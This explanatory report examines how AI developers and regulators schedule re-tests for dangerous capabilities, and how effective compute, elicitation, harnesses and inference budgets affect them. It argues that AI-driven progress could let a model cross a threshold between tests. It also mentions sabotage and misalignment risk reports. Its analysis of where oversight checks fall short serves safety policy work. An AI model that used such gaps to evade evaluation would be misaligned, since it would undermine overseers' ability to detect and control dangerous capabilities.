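# Effective-compute re-testing intervals when AI-driven algorithmic progress dominates

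## What a re-testing interval is and why tests are repeated

A re-testing interval is the amount of progress, or of time, that an AI developer lets pass before it repeats its tests for dangerous abilities. Such intervals come from the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in September 2023. In such a policy, a company names the abilities that would worry it (practical help with a biological weapon, for instance), tests its models for them, and commits to strengthening its protections or pausing when a model comes too close to having them. The template was *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities. The aim was to keep protective measures ahead of whatever the models could do. This is possible only if a company notices new abilities in time, which depends on how often it tests for them.

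METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December of that year, nine of which addressed when or how often to test. Some would test again whenever "effective compute", a measure of the effort that goes into training, had grown by a fixed multiple, or after a fixed number of months. A schedule like this works as long as the number that triggers a test tracks what the models can do. It could stop doing so if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI.

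### How developers build and improve a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its "weights") whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pre-training produces a "base model" that has taken in a lot of general information but does not yet suit any particular use.

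Post-training makes the base model useful. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by a person or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Post-training takes much less computation than pre-training, and the gains can be large relative to the computation used. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have used this method to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to begin with, it passes on existing abilities more readily than it produces new ones.

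A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that lets the same weights run code, browse the web, keep notes and follow a plan over many steps. Developers also now train many models to work through a problem in explicit steps before answering. These models often do better with more inference compute, which is the computation a model spends when someone uses it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, a model called s1 scores substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions as the computation per answer rises.

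After releasing a model, developers continue to fine-tune it and connect it to new sources of information, so it keeps gaining abilities without another round of pre-training.

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning, tools, prompting and scaffolding. For most of the past decade, progress came mainly from bigger training runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, though bigger training runs still help.

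### Evaluations, thresholds and elicitation

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places such a level where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what their existing tools allow. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

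A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers can't ethically carry out the harmful act from end to end, so they use stand-ins. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about how to synthesise a pathogen, or have specialists mark its free-form answers. They give a model with a scaffold some of the tasks that an attack would require. They also run trials that measure how much the model helps people with a difficult task. If the model does badly on these stand-ins, the developer has evidence that it lacks the underlying ability, and can argue that ordinary protections are enough.

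A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get the model to do it with the prompts, tools and computation they used. Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability before they judge it. The Google DeepMind researchers want testers to put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. They cite a case in which a better set-up, with tools and step-by-step reasoning, improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times.

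Testers have difficulty knowing when they have done enough. Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it could not guarantee it had elicited every relevant ability, and that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability from training the model to have it. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

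### Why one test is not enough

The simplest reason to repeat a test is that the model changes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later checkpoint of the same model (a saved state from further along in its development) finished in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance alone could produce that gap. But Anthropic gave its partners the later checkpoint, so the earlier result did not describe the model that people outside the company were using.

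A model's score can also change when only the setup around it changes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports such a case on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player must work out by playing. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to a test. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

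OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later got a similar result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model's best score is 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. On the model's "low" reasoning setting, the scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. Neither harness is wrong, and ARC Prize keeps the standard one so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The benchmark's puzzle games don't test dangerous capabilities, but evaluations that do also use a harness, so a model that seems safely below a threshold with one harness may seem close to it with another.

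Tests of dangerous cyber capabilities show that inference compute has the same effect. Working with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings allow (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which models read and write). With the larger budgets, the models succeeded more often and solved some previously unsolved cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the choice of token cap also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

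A developer therefore has reason to test again when it trains a new model, when it trains an existing one further, and when better tools or more computation become available for an unchanged model. METR allowed for this from the beginning, explaining in a footnote to its 2023 text that "scaling" includes improvements in plugins, prompting and fine-tuning methods as well as larger training runs.

### The interval and its two units

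The Google DeepMind researchers note that developers cannot run evaluations constantly. Trials with human subjects are especially slow, because they need enough participants, a good expert baseline and careful statistics. Developers therefore test at intervals and leave a safety buffer between the capability level that triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous.

Suppose a developer tests its models every four months and sets its alarm so that any model below it is at least six months of ordinary progress away from the threshold. If progress continues at that pace, a model that passes today will be tested again at least two months before it could become dangerous, which gives the developer time to prepare. Google DeepMind's safety framework follows this logic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a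 model may reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment.

Developers have measured the interval in compute, in time, or in both. In 2024, Anthropic tested models that had reached four times the compute of the last one it tested, and re-tested its most capable model every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning.

A re-testing interval can be measured as a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference method. If a developer doubles the operations in a training run and finds a method that needs half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

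The other unit is the month. In its later policy, as METR reproduces it, Anthropic explains that it used calendar time because it had no measure that could estimate the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements more precisely. A calendar rule is easy to check, but the amount of progress between tests depends on how fast models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a six-month interval, task length would grow about 1.7 times at the slower rate and about 2.4 times at the faster one. Two later models were well above both trends, and AISI could not yet say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

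### The argument against fixed intervals

AI-driven algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods, code, data or scaffolds that comes mainly from AI systems rather than human researchers. The argument that it would make fixed re-testing intervals ineffective has four premises.

1. Safety frameworks require new tests after fixed steps of effective compute or of time.
2. Effective compute, as developers can actually measure it, misses or misjudges much of the gain from algorithms, scaffolding and post-training.
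3. Automated research would produce mostly gains of that kind.
4. The safety buffers, and the time that testing takes, leave too little room to absorb what the measure misses.

If all four hold, a model could pass one evaluation and cross a capability threshold before the rule called for the next.

A re-testing rule based on effective compute can fail if the estimate misses some of the gains. Suppose a rule calls for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a buffer worth a sixfold increase. If better scaffolds and fine-tuning add the equivalent of another doubling that the estimate leaves out, the model will have gained the equivalent of an eightfold increase by the time the test is due, which exceeds the buffer. A calendar rule triggers a test on a set date whatever the source of the gains, but it can fail if progress speeds up. In the example with a six-month buffer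 and a test every four months, a doubling of the pace would use up the buffer in three months, so the test would come a month late.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Reading the frameworks is enough to establish whether they contain such rules, but the dates matter because companies revise them. Measurement can establish how much progress effective compute misses and, in principle, how large the buffers are. The claim about automated research is a forecast, and much of the argument depends on it. Without automated research, measured and actual progress could still differ, but developers could hope to learn the usual size of the gap and widen their buffers to match. Automated research would matter most if it enlarged the gap faster than developers could learn its size.

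## The re-testing rules that companies and regulators have written

The first premise of the argument was true in mid-2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a published policy that called for new tests after a fixed multiple of effective compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for them after a fixed number of months. As of October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped the multiple. Most of the remaining fixed numbers are intervals in months, and they more often determine when a company publishes or updates a report than when it runs a test. The exact wording of the rules matters because small differences determine which kinds of progress can trigger new tests.

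### The first numbers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases partway through a training run, and also every three months. A run that ended at sixteen times the effective compute of the last tested model would have needed tests at four and sixteen times. Anthropic also set elicitation effort at 1% of compute and called for a sixfold safety buffer.

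Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, and the October 2024 entry lists where the company fell short in the first year. The latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the testers had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation might, because if a test underestimates a model, the next interval starts from an estimate that is too low, even if the test was on time.

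OpenAI (2023) chose a smaller step. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023, it committed to evaluating its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". An algorithmic breakthrough was therefore a reason to test in its own right, though OpenAI did not define a major one. It also planned to test versions of the model that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safety measures in place.

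OpenAI's framework set its highest risk level for "model autonomy", called "critical", at the point where a model could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. One such improvement would have doubled effective compute and used up the whole re-testing interval, and a model that found one could presumably find another soon. Development would have stopped at this level, because OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk after safety measures was "high" or lower.

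Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted similar numbers that year. It planned quarterly tests, and earlier ones if a system's performance had grown sixfold. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 set only a time interval. The company would repeat its initial screening tests at least every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools.

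When a rule requires a new test after a set increase in effective compute, the time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) roughly estimates that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these make effective compute grow almost twelvefold a year. At that pace, it doubles in a little over three months, quadruples in just under seven and grows sixfold in just under nine.

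On these averages, the three-month rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have triggered re-testing well before the compute steps did. The compute steps would have mattered mainly when a company trained a model much bigger than its last one or found an unusually good method. OpenAI had no calendar rule, so its twofold step alone would have required three or four rounds of tests a year. The real timetable would have been less regular, because a single company's effective compute jumps when large training runs finish.

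### Anthropic's two-stage rule

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on October 15, 2024, and its testing rule lasted until February 2026. Anthropic kept the fourfold step in effective compute but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It also split the process into two stages, with a less demanding check to decide whether a model needed the more demanding one.

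In the first stage, the preliminary assessment, Anthropic asked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. The model did notably better on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, which Anthropic defined as a gain of "4x or more in Effective Compute".
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, measured in calendar time.

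The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing" was necessary.

Anthropic measured the gain in effective compute from the last *fully assessed* model, so a series of small improvements could not avoid a full assessment indefinitely, provided the preliminary tests registered them. For example, the company might fully assess one model, then train a second with twice its effective compute and a third with twice that of the second. Neither step is a fourfold gain, but the third model has four times the effective compute of the first and needs the full assessment.

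Anthropic intended to infer effective compute from test results rather than calculate it from the training budget and a list of algorithmic improvements. An increase of K meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks by as much as it would have if the baseline model's training compute had been multiplied by K. Anthropic planned to track the figure on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric with a similar one.

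A performance-based definition is useful for tracking AI-driven progress because it counts an improvement regardless of who or what found it. If an AI system invents a better training method, the pretrained model does better on the tests and its effective compute goes up. But the definition covers only the pretrained model. Gains from prompting, scaffolds and later fine-tuning came under the second condition, where six months of rapid progress counted the same as six months of slow progress.

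Anthropic's testing rule had no number for gains from post-training enhancements and used a fixed time interval instead. But in its footnote on the growth of compute and efficiency, Anthropic informally estimated that these enhancements multiplied progress by a further three times a year, which brought the total past pace to about 35 times a year. If the company had used this broader figure for testing, it would have reached a fourfold step in under five months on average, instead of nearly seven.

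The second stage, the comprehensive assessment, required four things:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and serious ways in which someone could misuse the model, and that it was evaluating every one that carried substantial risk.
- **Evaluations.** It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a poor result did not come from a badly designed test.
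- **Elicitation.** It had to show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results, using versions of the model without safety training. At a minimum, this meant some basic fine-tuning.
- **Forecasts.** It had to make informal predictions of whether further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round.

Ideally, Anthropic would finish all this work within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

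Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible" it meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. This exception for surprising advances is reasonable if they are rare. If AI systems began to produce better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods quickly, the exception would cover more and more of what could go wrong between assessments.

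Anthropic could also shorten the interval. If a model landed just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. This depended on someone noticing from the tests that the model was close to the threshold.

Version 2.0 had added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and version 2.1, in March 2025, split it into two levels. Anthropic would reach the higher level if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew in one year by as much as it had on average in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that average growth at 35 times a year, so two years' growth would be roughly a thousandfold. At the higher level, Anthropic required at least a much higher standard of security and a written case on the risks from models that pursue the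 wrong goals. It did not attach a shorter re-testing interval to the threshold, so the six-month calendar rule would still apply if the pace of progress doubled.

### OpenAI's move from compute to deployment

OpenAI was the first of these two companies to drop its compute step. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, no longer contains the twofold trigger. The list of twelve key changes at the end of the document omits this change, though it includes many smaller ones, such as a lower priority for safety drills.

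OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closest to explaining the missing twofold step. The company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI gave this as its reason for building a larger set of automated tests, and did not connect it with the missing step. But the connection is easy to draw, because if a model can become much better without a major training run, a rule based mainly on bigger runs will prompt re-testing at the wrong times.

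In place of the compute step, OpenAI tied its evaluations to deployment. The framework now covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold for which the company doesn't already have a suitable report on its safeguards. OpenAI's examples are:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
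- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights;
- smaller updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

This list covers some changes that a compute rule would miss. For example, when OpenAI enables fine-tuning for a released model, the training compute does not change, but outsiders can do more with the model. The last item is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to know that an update brought an unexpectedly large gain before the rule applies, and it would normally learn that by testing. By default, the company assumes that a model it fine-tunes or distils from one below the "High" threshold needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has grown significantly.

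OpenAI also dropped its blanket promise to evaluate before, during and after training. It now tests a checkpoint during development if its own forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A model could therefore improve for some time inside the company before a test is due, which matters if AI-driven progress first appears in the developer's own research. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

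The second version also introduced a distinction between two kinds of test. OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated, on every covered model before deployment. It sets a score in advance for each evaluation, and a result above that score suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include work with human experts and laboratory studies. OpenAI uses them to check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. As in Anthropic's two stages, a cheaper test can lead to a more expensive one, but OpenAI runs the cheaper test on every covered release rather than after a fixed amount of progress.

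For models that stay the same while the tools around them improve, OpenAI promised to monitor developments in elicitation and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it set no date. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI reassessed when it needed to, whereas they could have checked whether Anthropic had exceeded six months.

Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI set its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where either a model becomes a superhuman research scientist or a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Its example is progress equivalent to going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At that speed, OpenAI wrote, new risks could emerge so quickly that "our current oversight practices are insufficient to identify and mitigate" them. The company would stop further development until it had worked out suitable safeguards.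 OpenAI thus came close to admitting this report's central worry, although it had just removed the only fixed measure of progress from its testing rule. However, a company that tests every release would at least test more often as releases came faster.

### Anthropic's move to periodic reports

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5. That promise did not specify a multiple of effective compute that would trigger a report.

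Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so a model could approach one without anyone being able to tell whether the model had crossed it. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

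None of these reasons is about effective compute, so the end of the fourfold step doesn't show that Anthropic thought the measure had failed. But the company did describe one problem that directly affects re-testing. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with biological work, and the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A re-testing interval, whether set in compute or months, can't help much when the most informative test takes longer than the gap between models.

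The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and now requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or from automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this standard.

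Between reports, Anthropic publishes an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than every model for which it has published an analysis of the relevant risks. It also has 30 days to publish such an analysis after determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The new rule suits AI-driven progress better than the old one in at least one respect, because the reports must cover models that do autonomous research at Anthropic, regardless of their training compute or public availability. In other respects the rule is looser. "Significantly" has replaced "4x or more", and the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model goes into use. Each Risk Report must include capability evaluations for the models it covers, but Anthropic did not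 commit to running new ones, so an older model could appear in successive reports with the same results even if scaffolds had improved.

The 2026 policy still uses effective compute in only one place, a footnote to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if AI models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they plausibly double the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold scaleup.

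Version 3.4 clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. That is sensible for a calendar schedule, because the amount of progress between two reports depends on the total pace, whatever produces it. It is less reassuring if progress shifts from gains that pretraining tests detect to gains that only good elicitation would reveal. Anthropic admitted in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

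### What regulators ask for

Governments addressed re-testing later than companies did, and have mostly asked companies to write their own schedules. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" over a model's life. Developers choose these points and any numerical thresholds themselves, and may define them by time, training compute, inference compute or stage of development, among other things. The company frameworks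 of 2023 and 2024 did not count inference compute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under the Code and under California law, is an example of what a developer does with that freedom. For a model under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier integration into OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. The company will in any event decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

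- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference under the Code.

OpenAI therefore commits to making a decision every six months, and it may decide to do nothing. The first exception also depends on OpenAI knowing whether capabilities have changed, which for an unchanged model with better scaffolds would take a new test to find out. OpenAI wrote that it "may from time to time" run the lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. It did not name a multiple of training or inference compute as a trigger.

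California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act doesn't set a testing interval either, and leaves the timing of tests to the company. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

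The EU and California use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Both thresholds measure raw compute and don't adjust for algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, some of those models would fall outside the rules altogether, which is a more basic gap than late testing.

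### The position in October 2026

OpenAI's rule may be about to change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra, then an unreleased model, came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also strengthening its monitoring across the development process, building in safeguards earlier and applying tougher ones when it scales up post-training. These changes suggest closer attention to models during training, especially post-training, which the old compute step handled poorly. By Constantin's account, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute bill.

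In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it seems not to have done so in time. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, designates Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level in cybersecurity and still refers readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might be this capable, and it reached its conclusion after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. It did this because of concern about Astra in particular, not because a fixed interval had passed.

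Google DeepMind also dropped its numbers. In the second version of its framework, published in February 2025, it replaced the sixfold step and the three-month interval with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might mark an exceptional increase in capability. Naver is the only developer in the table whose multiple is not known to have been replaced in a later version, and it applied that multiple to performance.

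| Developer | Document | Compute step | Time step | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 1.0, September 2023 | 4x, including mid-training | 3 months | Ended October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | 4x since the last full assessment | 6 months | Ended February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Versions 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with off-cycle analyses | Current as of version 3.4 |
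| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | Ended April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | None | None; tests before covered deployments | In use in September 2026, rewrite under way |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, undated | None | Decision every 6 months on updating model reports | Supplements the Preparedness Framework for EU and California law |
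| Google DeepMind | Version 1, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Ended February 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | 6x, in performance | 3 months | No known change |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | None | 6 months | No known change |

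## Effective compute and how it is estimated

The 2x, 4x and 6x steps in the companies' rules are multiples of effective compute, which combines the operations in a training run with improvements in algorithms. A developer can count the operations but can only estimate the improvements. The second premise of the argument is that this estimate leaves out or mismeasures much of the gain. Mismeasurement is a problem even in pre-training, where the measure should work best. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2x to about 10x per year, and most have wide error ranges.

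### The definition

Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is training compute in FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate A by dividing the compute a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance by the compute the new method needs to reach it. The reference method has an A of 1, so E is the training compute the reference method would need to match the new model.

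A re-testing rule depends on the ratio of effective compute between two models. Suppose a developer has tested a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Its researchers then find a recipe (a set of choices about architecture, data and training method) that needs a third of the compute for the same result, and they use it in a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. C has doubled and A has tripled, so effective compute has grown sixfold, and a fourfold rule calls for a new test. Neither change alone would have triggered that rule, but the new recipe alone would have triggered OpenAI's old rule of more than 2x. A rule based on raw FLOP would count only the doubling.

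Effective compute also differs from cost. If chip prices halve, the same run becomes cheaper but its effective compute stays the same. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that some advances save time and energy without changing the number of operations. One example is FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the main steps in a language model. Such advances leave A unchanged and raise effective compute only if the developer uses the savings for a larger run.

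Effective compute does not measure what a model can do, and a fourfold increase may or may not bring a dangerous ability. Anthropic nevertheless used it as a stand-in for capability in one part of version 2.2 of its policy. If a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute.

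Anthropic's definition of effective compute included fine-tuning improvements in version 1.0 but not in version 2.2. In the version 1.0 evaluation protocol, Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute the same model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. In the version 2.2 glossary, Anthropic called it a "scaling trend-based metric that accounts for both FLOPs and algorithmic improvements", and a footnote tied it to the performance of a pretrained model.

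In some recent work, such as Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "effective compute" instead means the amount of AI research that a fixed stock of chips can do by running trained models. This amount depends on inference compute, not training compute, so growth in one sense does not imply equal growth in the other.

### Reading the gain off scaling curves

A developer that has both the old recipe and the new one can measure A by experiment:

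1. Choose a measure of performance. In pre-training this is usually cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text.
2. Train several small models with the old recipe, each with more compute than the last, and record the loss of each.
3. Do the same with the new recipe.
4. Fit a curve of loss against compute for each recipe.
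5. Pick a loss, read off how much compute each recipe needs to reach it, and divide the old figure by the new one.

On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, A is the horizontal gap between the two curves.

The curves usually follow a power law, L = L₀ + a × C^(−b). L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, a sets the curve's height, and b sets its steepness. If both recipes have the same L₀ and b, the gap is the same at every scale, and A = (a_old / a_new)^(1/b). If b differs, the gap widens or narrows as compute grows, so A has no single value.

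Gundlach and colleagues ran this experiment on the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. Their Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at an easy loss target, 29 times as much at a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. The same pair of recipes therefore has several correct values of A, depending on the loss target and scale.

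Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because b is small. Gundlach and colleagues measured it at 0.093 in one comparison. At that value, quadrupling the compute lowers the reducible part of the loss (everything above L₀) by only 12%, and a 1% error in the reducible loss shifts the compute estimate by about 11%. An error in b matters more. In a 2022 scaling study, Hoffmann and colleagues found a b of 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. With that b, the same 12% drop corresponds to only 2.3 times the compute, so a developer that used the wrong b could mistake a fourfold gain for a 2.3-fold one and not run the test.

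A developer might instead keep a list of improvements and multiply their gains. Gundlach and colleagues checked this method by changing the components of a small Transformer one at a time, and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain over the LSTM was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. A developer that relied on such a list would overestimate its progress almost threefold and test too early, which is safer than testing too late.

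Choosing the old recipe's settings carelessly leads to the same mistake. Each recipe has settings, such as how much each training step adjusts the weights, and performs badly if they are wrong. Researchers long thought that SGD, a common training method, was much worse for Transformers than another method, Adam. A later study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found only a very small difference once the settings were right.

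### Test-set loss or tests in risk-relevant domains

Anthropic also changed its planned measurement method. In version 1.0, it planned to track growth in the model's capabilities, for example by cross-entropy loss on a test set. In version 2.2, it looked for a gain on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.

Test-set loss reflects improvements in architecture, training methods and the balance between model size and amount of data, but it reflects improvements in the data itself less well. Gundlach and colleagues note that loss depends on the text used, which makes datasets hard to compare. A model trained on more computer code might become much better at finding software flaws but no better at predicting encyclopedia articles. Loss also does not reflect the gains from instruction fine-tuning, which makes a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient.

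Automated tests are closer to what the policy is meant to detect, but their scores are harder to convert into a multiple of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the relationship as an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (c − d))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model's capability is c, the benchmark's difficulty is d, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. A developer therefore needs tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current models, and must replace them as the models improve.

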